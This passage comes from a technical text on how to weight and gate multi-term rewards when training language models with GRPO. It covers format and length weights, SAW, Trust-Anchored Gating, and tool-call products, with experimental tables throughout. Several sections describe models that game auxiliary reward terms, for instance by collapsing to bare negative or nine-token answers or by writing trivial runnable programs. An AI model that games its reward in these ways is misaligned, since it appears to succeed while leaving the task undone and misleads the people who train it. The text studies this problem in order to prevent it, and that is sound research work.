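It is less clear why the 4B model resisted the negative-answer term but not the brevity term. Training on correctness alone may have made the brevity shortcut easier to find. When Li and colleagues trained the 4B model this way, the share of its responses under 200 tokens rose from 1 to 20 percent, while negative answers rose only from 0.5 to 4 percent. But the 1.7B model followed a similar pattern and collapsed under both terms, which weakens this explanation.

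The exception is unlikely to be a fluke of one run, because Li and colleagues saw the same pattern with Rubric Dropout, which ignores the auxiliary term in a random half of the groups. Training collapsed in the same three settings, and the 4B model again kept its accuracy with the negative-answer term. The 4B model might still have collapsed after 500 steps, since the 30B model collapsed only late in its run.

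### A format weight that helped

In those experiments, a model could earn reward from the auxiliary terms without solving anything. A format term can be more useful, because a model often has to produce the required format before it can succeed.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Formulating Dynamic Programming Problems with Large Language Models*, measured how the weight of a format term affects accuracy. Dynamic programming is a method for planning a sequence of decisions, such as how much stock a shop should order each week when demand is uncertain. Their model reads a problem in ordinary language, sets it up mathematically and writes a program to solve it. The format term rewards a program that runs, and the weights of the two terms add up to 1.

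The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 113,000 synthetic examples and then trained it with GRPO, using four rollouts per problem. The table shows accuracy on 90 easy and 42 hard textbook problems.

| Format weight | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.0% | 21.4% | 34.1% |
| 0 | 46.7% | 31.0% | 41.7% |
| 0.05 | 61.1% | 33.3% | 52.3% |
| 0.2 | 66.7% | 40.5% | 58.3% |
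| 0.3 | 62.2% | 35.7% | 53.8% |
| 0.5 | 53.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% |

The model did best with a format weight of 0.2, solving 22 more problems than with a weight of 0. Zhou and colleagues describe 0.5 as too high, but the model still solved nine more problems with that weight than with no format term. With one score per weight and only 132 problems, the 4.5-point gap between 0.2 and 0.3 could be chance, as could the gap between 0 and 0.5. The 16.6-point gap between 0 and 0.2 is much more convincing. Scores rose and then fell as the weight increased, similar to what Jin and colleagues found for a search agent's format weight, but the model in this experiment had far more to gain.

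Zhou and colleagues attribute the gain to partial credit, which gives the model a signal before it can solve many problems. They attribute the decline at 0.5 to reward hacking, in which the model writes simple programs that run instead of attempting the harder reasoning. They do not report how often programs ran at each weight or whether the programs became simpler, so the reward-hacking explanation is untested.

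The results by difficulty do not fit the trivial-program explanation well. Writing a trivial program should help the model most on hard problems, where a serious attempt seldom succeeds. But as the weight rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the number of correct answers fell from 60 to 48 on the easy problems and only from 17 to 16 on the hard ones.

The reward formula also limits how often such hacking pays. Suppose a serious attempt gives the right answer with probability c and fails to run with probability k. Otherwise it runs but gives a wrong answer. With w_f as the format weight, its average reward is c + (1 − c − k)w_f, while a trivial program that always runs and is always wrong earns w_f. The serious attempt pays more when

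$$c\,(1-w_f) > k\,w_f$$

For the reward to favour a serious attempt, the attempt has to succeed at least a quarter as often as it fails to run if the format weight is 0.2, and more often than it fails to run if the weight is 0.5. The final model, trained with a weight of 0.2, produced a program that ran for 85.7 percent of problems, so even a weight of 0.5 would probably have favoured the serious attempt on many of them.

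This differs from Li and colleagues' threshold because every correct program also runs, whereas a worked solution is often too long to earn the brevity bonus. A weight of 0.5 can therefore be seriously harmful for one auxiliary term even if it is harmless for another.

### Weights that change during training

If the best weight depends on what the model can already do, it makes sense to adjust it during training. One way is to set a target for the share of responses that earn the auxiliary term. Li and colleagues tested this with a target of at least half. The weight started at 0.5, rose while the share was below half and fell while it was above. Once most responses earned the term, the weight reached zero within about 20 steps, and the model then trained on correctness alone.

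The adjustment came too late for both Qwen3 models. Pass@4 ended at 0.140 and 0.222 with the brevity term and at 0.035 and 0.040 with the negative-answer term. By the time the weight reached zero, the models probably wrote too few worked solutions for the correctness term to reinforce. Two Llama models kept accuracy above 60 percent with the brevity term but collapsed with the negative-answer term.

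He, Bi and colleagues proposed a different rule in *SAW*, short for Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting. It gives more weight to terms whose scores still vary, on the assumption that a term with nearly uniform scores has little left to teach. For each batch, it calculates a term's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation σ divided by the mean μ, and sets the weight to that term's share of the total:

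$$\text{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad \omega_k = \frac{\text{CV}_k}{\sum_l \text{CV}_l}$$

If a term can be negative, SAW first shifts its scores so that the lowest possible score is about zero. For example, it shifts the tool-calling correctness score from *ToolRL* from a range of −3 to 3 to a range of 0 to 6. If the shifted scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, the coefficient is 0.2. The weight of a format term worth 0 or 1 depends on how many responses have the correct format.

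| Correctly formatted responses | Format coefficient | Format weight | Correctness weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

He, Bi and colleagues designed SAW after watching a tool-calling model learn correctness before format, the reverse of the order in most of the experiments described earlier. The model's correctness score rose quickly and levelled off around step 25 to 30, while its format score stayed near zero and improved only afterwards. This may be because the correctness score had a range six times as wide as the format score. With SAW, the format score rose sooner and correctness improved at about the same rate as before.

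The effect on held-out accuracy was small. The scores in the table come from a newer version of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard than the one in *GDPO*, so they cannot be compared with those given earlier.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO with SAW | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |

SAW scored higher in all four comparisons, but never by more than about one point. Each score averages four evaluations, which reduces the noise from sampling answers but not the noise from training. He, Bi and colleagues conclude that SAW closes most of the gap between GRPO and GDPO. That is true of the 1.5B model but not of the 3B model, where GDPO scored below GRPO.

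They also trained the 1.5B model to summarise Reddit posts, with a language-model judge scoring quality and conciseness from 0 to 10 each. SAW raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. The same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so some of these gains may be specific to that judge.

The method at least added little to the time per training step, 0.9 to 2.7 percent. An alternative that compares the gradients of the separate terms added 159 to 189 percent and reached similar accuracy.

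SAW measures how much a term varies, regardless of its importance to the designer. When correct answers are rare and format is nearly perfect, SAW shifts weight to correctness, as a designer would want. But it also gives a large weight to a shortcut that the model has barely discovered. Before training, about 5 percent of the 4B Qwen3 model's answers were correct and 0.5 percent were negative. Under SAW, the negative-answer term would start with about 76 percent of the weight. Its weight would fall once the model exploited the term, but the target-based method shows that such a drop can come too late.

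A designer can counter this by multiplying SAW's weights by fixed priorities, but that brings back the problem of choosing fixed values. He, Bi and colleagues tested only rewards with two terms, and neither term was a deliberate shortcut.

### The length weight

A term can also be so easy to satisfy that its weight makes little difference. Liu, Dong and colleagues found this when they trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a reasoning model, on 40,000 competition math problems. A correct answer earned 1 point, and a response of at most 4,000 tokens earned a length bonus. They tried bonuses of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, training for 500 steps with 16 rollouts per problem.

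The table shows accuracy, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets. AIME is the set of 30 hard competition problems used earlier, and the average covers five mathematics tests.

| Length weight | AIME, GRPO | AIME, GDPO | Average, GRPO | Average, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% (85.6%) | 55.4% (85.6%) | 68.0% (54.2%) | 68.0% (54.2%) |
| 1 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) |
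| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 67.8% (1.0%) | 68.7% (0.5%) |
| 0.5 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 68.7% (0.9%) | 68.6% (0.5%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) |

Reducing the length term's weight to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often responses exceeded the length limit. At 0.25, the share of AIME responses over the limit roughly doubled under GRPO, but more than 95 percent stayed within it. The weight probably had little effect because the length term stops affecting the updates once every rollout in a group is short enough. A smaller weight may slow the move to short responses without changing where it ends. In a similar run with a 1.5B model, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 steps, and correctness dipped as the length score rose.

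The weight may have had some effect on accuracy. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy rose by 3.1 points as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25, but that is about one problem out of 30, and the average over five tests shows no steady trend. Every version was less accurate on AIME than the original model.

Unlike Li and colleagues' models, this one did not collapse into bare guesses, even with equal weights. Its token limit was 4,000 rather than 200, which left room for many correct solutions. It also started with a much higher success rate, so most groups would have contained correct answers.

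Equal weights still created an awkward tie. A correct response of 4,100 tokens earned 1 point, the same as a wrong response of 3,900. Liu, Dong and colleagues removed the tie by paying the length bonus only for correct answers:

| Response | Any short response, weight 1 | Any short response, weight 0.25 | Correct short response, weight 1 | Correct short response, weight 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
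| Correct, within the limit | 2 | 1.25 | 2 | 1.25 |
| Correct, over the limit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong, within the limit | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, over the limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With this condition, the weight had a clearer effect on length:

| Length weight | AIME, GRPO | AIME, GDPO | Average, GRPO | Average, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) | 68.3% (10.7%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
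| 0.75 | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) | 70.0% (14.6%) | 70.4% (12.1%) |
| 0.5 | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) | 70.4% (17.1%) | 70.8% (12.3%) |
| 0.25 | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) | 70.6% (20.2%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

Under GRPO, more responses exceeded the limit with each reduction in the weight. Under GDPO, most of the change came when the weight fell from 1 to 0.75, and further reductions had little effect on AIME.

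Average accuracy was higher with the condition than without it in seven of the eight comparisons and the same in the eighth, GRPO with a weight of 1. Liu, Dong and colleagues used that case to conclude that GRPO could not turn the looser length constraint into a meaningful gain. At the three lower weights, the condition raised GRPO's average accuracy by 1.7 to 2.2 points, about as much as GDPO's.

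Withholding the bonus from wrong answers also let the model write longer responses, and the extra room to reason may account for some of the improvement. No run without this condition allowed nearly as many long responses, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

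## Paying the other terms only when the answer is right

Giving the other terms a smaller weight reduces the credit a wrong answer can earn from them, while a gate removes that credit by counting those terms only when the answer is right. Xie and colleagues' credit for sub-answers and Liu, Dong and colleagues' restricted length bonus, both described earlier, use gates. In both experiments, the gate usually raised accuracy. Some forms of gate also withhold credit from right answers.

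### Four rollouts, four gates

Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and correct format is worth 0.2. Let c be the correctness score, f the format score, and σ(c) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶜ) the sigmoid function.

| Rollout | Plain sum: c + 0.2f | Hard gate: 0.2f counts only if c = 1 | Smooth gate: c + cσ(c) × 0.2f | Product: c × f | Both required: min(c, f) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, well formatted | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.15 | 1 | 1 |
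| Right, badly formatted | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, well formatted | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four gates give wrong answers zero reward, but they differ in how they score the right answer in the wrong format. If these rollouts form one GRPO group, that answer gets an advantage of +0.81 under the hard gate. Under the last two rules it gets −0.58, the same as the wrong answers.

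When every score is 0 or 1, the product and the both-required rule give the same result. They differ with graded scores, where two scores of 0.5 give 0.25 under the product and 0.5 under the both-required rule. The hard and smooth gates differ on near misses. The answer "McComb" fails an exact match, so a hard gate based on exact match is 0, but the answer's F1 of 0.67 gives a smooth gate of 0.44.

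A gate also keeps the weight from canceling out at the cold start. In a group with no right answer, every rollout scores 0, so the model no longer learns from differences in format. Under the hard gate, the weight still cancels out in groups where every answer is right.

### A medical search agent

*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared added and gated format credit on an agent that searches the web to answer difficult medical questions, mostly in Chinese. The team started from Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. After supervised fine-tuning, they trained it with GRPO, using 16 questions per step and eight rollouts per question.

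When they added format credit to the correctness score, the format score rose steadily while correctness oscillated without a clear upward trend. The agent had learned to produce some answer before it ran out of space in its context window, even a wrong one, because a finished rollout earned the format credit. They then switched to a hard gate:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{answer correct, format correct} \\ 0.8 & \text{answer correct, format incorrect} \\ 0 & \text{answer wrong} \end{cases}$$

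With the gate, correctness rose steadily and the format score also rose. The agent finished more often too. Finishing alone no longer earned any reward, but the correctness term still encouraged it because a right answer requires a finished rollout. On BrowseComp-ZH, a set of hard search questions in Chinese, the share of questions the agent completed within its limits rose from 67.6 percent before reinforcement learning to 72.5 percent after.

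The project compared the two rewards only by their training curves, with one run of each, and reports no held-out scores for the run with added credit. The gated run's accuracy on the project's own held-out test of 140 medical questions rose from 52.2 percent after fine-tuning to 55.7 percent after reinforcement learning, a gain of about five questions.

The result seems to conflict with Jin and colleagues' experiments, where adding format credit raised accuracy in eight of twelve comparisons. The difference probably comes from the starting models. Jin and colleagues' largest gains came from base models that still had to learn how to call a search engine. Lin and colleagues' agent had already learned this from examples, so it had little left to learn from format credit for wrong answers.

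### A gate with a proof

Li and colleagues propose a gate called Trust-Anchored Gating, or TAG. One term is the anchor, usually correctness, and the others count only if the anchor is satisfied. With one anchor r_P and one auxiliary term r_A, the reward is

$$R = r_P \cdot \frac{1 + \lambda\,r_A}{1+\lambda}$$

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, their usual setting, a wrong answer earns 0, a right one earns 0.5 and a right one that also satisfies the auxiliary term earns 1. The medical agent's reward has the same form with λ = 0.25, since 1/1.25 = 0.8.

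They prove that in their three-action model this gate reverses the drift described earlier. If worked solutions sometimes succeed (ρ above 0) and the compatibility η is below 1, GRPO converges on the worked solution from any starting point and for any positive λ. A bare guess and a worked solution each earn 1 with probability η. When they don't, the guess earns 0, but the worked solution earns 1/(1 + λ) with probability ρ, so its average reward is higher by (1 − η)ρ/(1 + λ). A response that satisfies only the auxiliary term gets the lowest possible reward, so its advantage is never positive. The elimination steps of the earlier proof, with the roles swapped, then leave only the worked solution.

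On the hard question from the previous section, the guess scored higher with weights of 0.9 and 0.1. With the gate and λ = 1, the worked solution scores higher, by 0.12 to 0.10. A lead this small can take many updates to have an effect. In one simulated case with a low success rate and high compatibility, the worked solution needed 1.2 million updates to reach 99 percent, compared with 395 in an easy case.

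The table shows what happened when Li and colleagues trained the Qwen3 models with this gate.

| Model and auxiliary term | Pass@4, correctness only | Pass@4, gated |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, brevity | 0.481 | 0.453 |
| 1.7B, negative answers | 0.481 | 0.494 |
| 1.7B, programs under 60 ms | 0.325 | 0.355 |
| 1.7B, programs under 3 ms | 0.325 | 0.335 |
| 4B, brevity | 0.634 | 0.581 |
| 4B, negative answers | 0.634 | 0.632 |
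| 4B, programs under 60 ms | 0.593 | 0.595 |
| 4B, programs under 3 ms | 0.593 | 0.585 |

None of the eight runs collapsed, and the gate clearly lowered accuracy only with the brevity term. With that term, the 4B model's answers became 44 percent shorter, falling from 310 to 175 tokens, and the share that were both right and under 200 tokens rose from 11.8 to 33.2 percent. The 30B model kept its accuracy with the negative-answer term (71.1 percent, compared with 70.8 percent for correctness alone) and lost 4.5 points with the brevity term. With three terms at once, the 4B model reached 45.2 percent with the gate and 1.8 percent with equal weights.

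The Llama models lost more accuracy when rewarded for brevity. Their accuracy fell from 76.6 percent with a reward for correctness alone to 65.7 percent for the 3B model and 62.7 percent for the 8B model. This can happen because, with λ = 1, a short right answer gets twice the reward of a long one, so shortening answers raises the average reward as long as the model keeps more than half of its accuracy. Gating stops wrong answers from getting the bonus, but it doesn't remove the incentive to shorten right ones.

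Wrong answers can also become shorter, even though they get no reward for brevity. After gated training, 55 percent of the 1.7B model's responses were under 200 tokens, and about 70 percent of those were wrong. The model probably learned to be brief on questions where short answers got a bonus, and then answered other questions briefly too.

The proof that any λ works relies on the three-action model, in which a guess and a worked solution are equally likely to earn both terms. That assumption failed in these experiments, where the 1.7B model that gave bare guesses was right and brief 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 4.3 percent for the model trained on correctness alone. With λ = 1, the second model would have the higher average reward (0.18 versus 0.12), but with λ = 4, the guessing model would (0.12 versus 0.10). Training with λ = 4 did not collapse, because the model learned to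 write shorter worked solutions, which earned 0.18. Its accuracy was 25.4 percent, compared with 28.2 percent at λ = 1, so the choice of λ mattered less than these averages might suggest.

### Choosing the term to trust

The theorem assumes that the anchor is the term the designer cares about most. Li and colleagues choose it automatically. They train a copy of the original model on each term alone for 300 steps, then measure how far each copy has moved. With π₀ as the original model, π_k as the copy trained on term k, and responses y written by that copy,

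$$\text{drift}_k = \frac{\text{mean of } \log \pi_k(y) - \log \pi_0(y)}{\text{mean length of } y}$$

The term with the smallest drift becomes the anchor, and training restarts from the original model. The reasoning is that a shortcut, such as always giving a negative answer, produces text the original model would almost never write, so it shows up as a large drift when measured on the copy's own responses. When Li and colleagues measured drift on the original model's responses instead, brevity had a smaller drift than correctness for the 4B model, because those responses hardly ever contained the shortcut.

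Their method chose correctness as the anchor in all eight settings, where the auxiliary terms drifted 2.8 to 23 times as far. But small drift indicates familiar behaviour, which may not be what the designer wants. In the three-action model, a behaviour with an initial probability of p has a drift of −log p once training has made it certain. By that formula, a format that the model already follows 90 percent of the time would have a drift of 0.11, while correct answers that start at 5 percent would have a drift of 3.0, so the method would choose format as the anchor. Real training does not always follow this pattern. In the 1.7B model, 64 percent of programs already finished within 3 milliseconds, yet correctness still had the smaller drift. A designer who knows that correctness is the goal can make it the anchor without measuring drift.

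### Why requiring both terms fails

Li and colleagues also tested the both-required rule, which likewise gives no reward when only the auxiliary term is satisfied. With the brevity term, both Qwen3 models still collapsed to nine-token answers, with pass@4 scores of 0.142 and 0.219.

The cause is how the rule treats a long right answer. Consider a group of eight with one lucky short guess, three long right answers and four wrong answers. The advantages are:

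| Response | Correctness only | Gate, λ = 1 | Both required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and right (one) | +1.00 | +1.98 | +2.65 |
| Long and right (three) | +1.00 | +0.54 | −0.38 |
| Wrong (four) | −1.00 | −0.90 | −0.38 |

Under the both-required rule, the update penalizes three of the four right answers exactly as much as the wrong ones and reinforces only the guess. Under this rule, a guess and a worked solution would earn the same average reward in the three-action model, so being correct would no longer give the worked solution an advantage.

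The negative-answer term failed differently. With it, the model could earn a reward only on the few problems whose correct answer was negative. The 1.7B model learned slowly and reached 0.387, compared with 0.481 for correctness alone. The 4B model gave negative answers 76 percent of the time and fell to 0.051, probably because every rewarded answer was negative, while a negative answer to any other problem was not penalized, since all eight attempts at that problem scored 0.

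The direction of a gate therefore matters, because a right answer always earns some reward when auxiliary credit depends on correctness, but can lose that reward when credit for correctness depends on an auxiliary term. Sarangi and Salam's reward makes correctness depend on format, checking the answer only after the format has passed. This is fairly safe because almost any right answer can be put in the required tags, but the same gate is dangerous with a term that most good answers cannot satisfy.

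### A gate that opens gradually

Verma used a smooth gate to repair the search agent whose accuracy fell under a five-term sum. The new reward is

$$R = \text{F1} + \text{F1}\cdot\sigma(\text{F1})\,\big(w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}\big)$$

The table gives the gate's value at different F1 scores, with the sigmoid factor shown separately.

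| F1 | Sigmoid factor | Gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.052 |
| 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.172 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.311 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.468 |
| 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.731 |

The sigmoid contributes little, since it varies only between 0.50 and 0.73. Multiplying by F1 does most of the work.

Verma's better argument for a smooth gate over a hard one is that it gives some credit to near misses. However, it gives the same credit to wrong answers that share words with the reference. "Jackson, Mississippi" has an F1 of 0.5, so the gate is 0.31 even though the answer names the wrong city. Verma also argues that a hard gate would make training unstable because it jumps at the boundary, while a smooth one keeps the reward differentiable, but GRPO never differentiates the reward.

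The gate also switches off the penalties when the answer is wrong. The table ignores the other two penalties and uses the earlier example's weights of 0.3 for an answer that the retrieved text supports and −0.1 for each search.

| Rollout | Plain sum | Smooth gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right and supported, 2 searches | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| Right and supported, 20 searches | −0.70 | −0.24 |
| Wrong, name copied from a passage, 1 search | 0.20 | 0 |
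| Wrong and unsupported, 2 searches | −0.20 | 0 |
| Wrong and unsupported, 20 searches | −2.00 | 0 |

The copied name no longer adds to the reward, which was the purpose of the change. But a wrong answer now scores the same after 20 searches as after two, so nothing discourages useless searching on questions the agent can't answer. The second row shows a worse problem, because a right answer after 20 searches scores higher than a wrong one after 20 in the plain sum but lower with the gate. This reversal happens whenever the penalties exceed the grounding credit by more than about 1.37, and training would then discourage the agent from finding answers slowly. Verma's agent had a limit of about four turns, so it probably never reached that point. Lin and colleagues' agent might have, since it averaged 24 to 37 tool calls on BrowseComp questions it answered correctly. Capping the total penalty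 would prevent the reversal.

A later chapter of Verma's book, on agents that navigate websites, avoids part of this problem by dividing the terms into three classes. Format terms, safety terms and penalties for repeated actions apply whether or not the task succeeds. Progress rewards require a check that something changed, such as a form field now holding the right value. Only efficiency and similar terms depend on the task succeeding. The chapter reports no experiment testing this division.

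The search agent's ablations changed one part of the design at a time:

| Version | Outcome |
|---|---|
| F1 alone | Collapsed, with too many searches |
| Plain sum, no gate | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate, without Clip-Cov | Survived, but accuracy fluctuated and multi-document questions got worse |
| Gate with a constant value | Worst of the four |

Clip-Cov limits certain updates to keep the model's outputs varied. Because the plain-sum run did not collapse, Verma concludes that the gate improves training quality but is not what prevents a collapse. The last row is hard to interpret because, if the constant did not depend on the answer, this version was a plain sum with different weights. Its poor result may then be due more to the weights than to the gating. The comparison also describes outcomes in words, without accuracy figures.

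The gated agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, averaged 28.2 percent exact match on six datasets, compared with 33.9 percent for the published 3B *Search-R1* agent, although the gated agent did better on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. *Search-R1* was trained with larger batches, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward.

### Multiplying tool-call scores

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, used a product to score tool calls. The agent, based on Qwen3-14B, helps financial advisers look up portfolios, funds and market data. Its tool-call score is

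$$R_{\text{cor}} = S_{\text{name}} \times S_{\text{coverage}} \times S_{\text{parameters}}$$

The name score is 0 if the agent calls a tool that does not exist and 1 otherwise. Coverage is the share of required tools that the agent called, and the last factor is the accuracy of the parameters. The table compares the product with a simple average for a request that needs two tools.

| Calls | Product | Average |
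|---|---|---|
| Both tools, 80% of parameters right | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| One of the tools, parameters right | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Both tools, parameters right, plus an invented tool | 0 | 0.67 |
| One of the tools, parameters right, plus an invented tool | 0 | 0.50 |

If the three factors are averaged, accurate parameters can compensate for an invented tool. If they are multiplied, each factor counts only when the others are above zero. This is much like the both-required rule, but it is safer here because a correct set of calls satisfies all three factors, whereas a long but correct answer can lose its reward under the both-required rule.

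The total reward adds three more terms to the tool-call score:

$$R = R_{\text{format}} + R_{\text{cor}} + R_{\text{efficiency}} + R_{\text{compliance}}$$

Format is worth 0 or 1. Efficiency is worth 1 if the agent takes no more steps than necessary, and less for each extra step. According to Liu, a badly formatted rollout can never receive positive reinforcement, but the published sum contains no such veto. Under that sum, a badly formatted rollout with perfect calls would earn 2 of the 3 points, and so would a well-formatted, efficient rollout that calls entirely the wrong tools. The product therefore applies only to the tool-call score, and the other terms can still reward bad work.

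The compliance term is 0, or −10 if the response breaks a rule, for example by guaranteeing an investment return. It applies to right and wrong answers alike, so it avoids the weakness of penalties inside a gate, which don't apply to wrong answers. An otherwise perfect response that breaks a rule scores 3 − 10 = −7, below every compliant response. Liu found that a penalty of 5 was too weak and that 20 was no better than 10.

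The ranking cannot explain this, because a penalty of 5 already puts every violation below zero. What changes is the rest of the group. Suppose four rollouts score 3, three poor ones score 1, and one otherwise perfect rollout breaks a rule:

| Penalty | Advantage, good rollouts | Advantage, poor rollouts | Advantage, violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | +0.83 | −0.38 | −2.19 |
| 10 | +0.63 | 0.00 | −2.53 |
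| 20 | +0.51 | +0.20 | −2.62 |

Increasing the penalty barely strengthens the update against the violation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which also grows. A larger penalty also raises the advantage of poor but compliant responses, and at a penalty of 20 the update reinforces them.

Liu tested the versions on 500 requests from the deployed assistant:

| Training | Tool errors | Tasks completed |
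|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 38% | 68% |
| GRPO, success or failure only | 21% | 82% |
| GRPO, tool-call scores added | 22% | 80% |
| GRPO, tool-call scores multiplied | 15% | 88% |
| Multiplied, without efficiency | 17% | 85% |
| Multiplied, without compliance | 15% | 87% |

Adding the scores instead of multiplying them raised tool errors by 7 points and cut completed tasks by 8 points. The added scores did no better than a reward for success or failure alone. The choice of 500 requests is unlikely to explain the 8-point gap, but each version has only one score. In Qian and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, added partial credit beat an all-or-nothing score. Their models were smaller and usually started without fine-tuning, so they may have needed credit for partly correct calls more than a fine-tuned 14B model did.

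The compliance penalty mattered less than its size suggests. Violations fell most, to 0.8 percent of responses, after a further stage that trained the model on pairs of acceptable and unacceptable responses chosen by compliance officers. Many violations were implied recommendations that the automatic checker missed.

### What a gate costs

When the agent almost never succeeds, every answer in most groups is wrong, so all the gated rewards in those groups are zero and provide no signal. Li and colleagues' theorem has the same limit, because the model learns nothing if neither a guess nor a worked solution can be right.

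In Zhou and colleagues' planning model, gating the format term would have been equivalent to removing it. The term rewarded programs that ran, and it raised accuracy substantially. Because every correct program runs, a gated version would add the same amount to the reward for every correct program and nothing for the rest.

With a gate, good partial work also gets no reward. The agent that found both facts about the fragrance and then answered "New Orleans" would get nothing for its searches. In the tool-calling example, one invented name removes the reward for two correct calls.

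A gate also makes errors in the correctness check more harmful. When the checker accepts a wrong answer, as in Moya and colleagues' experiment, every other term reinforces the mistake. When it rejects a right answer, the agent gets no reward. Under the weights in the first section, an agent that did all the research and answered "McComb" would fail an exact match, earning 0.5 from a plain sum but 0 from a hard gate. Liu describes a case in which someone renamed a field in one of the connected systems, and every accuracy score was zero for two days. With the product, the whole tool-call score would also have been zero, and any training during that time would have rewarded only format, efficiency and compliance.

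Researchers usually address the missing signal by first fine-tuning the model on worked examples, as Lin and colleagues and Liu both did. In *ToolRLA*, 45 percent of rollouts already had a tool-call score above zero when reinforcement learning began, and the share rose to 78 percent. These results therefore show that gates work for agents that already succeed fairly often.

Another option is to give partial credit, which provides some signal early in training but also rewards wrong answers that overlap with the reference. Verma warns that the smooth gate worked only because F1 was above zero in a meaningful share of rollouts.

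A curriculum can instead start with easier questions, or with a soft gate that becomes hard once the agent sometimes succeeds, as Verma suggests. With a soft gate, however, the model can settle on a shortcut before the gate becomes hard. In Li and colleagues' experiments with an adjustable weight, removing the auxiliary credit after the model had learned the shortcut usually did not restore the lost accuracy. Lin and colleagues removed training questions that were too easy or too hard to produce a useful signal. The agent then gets no direct practice on the hardest questions unless the developer adds them back as the agent improves.
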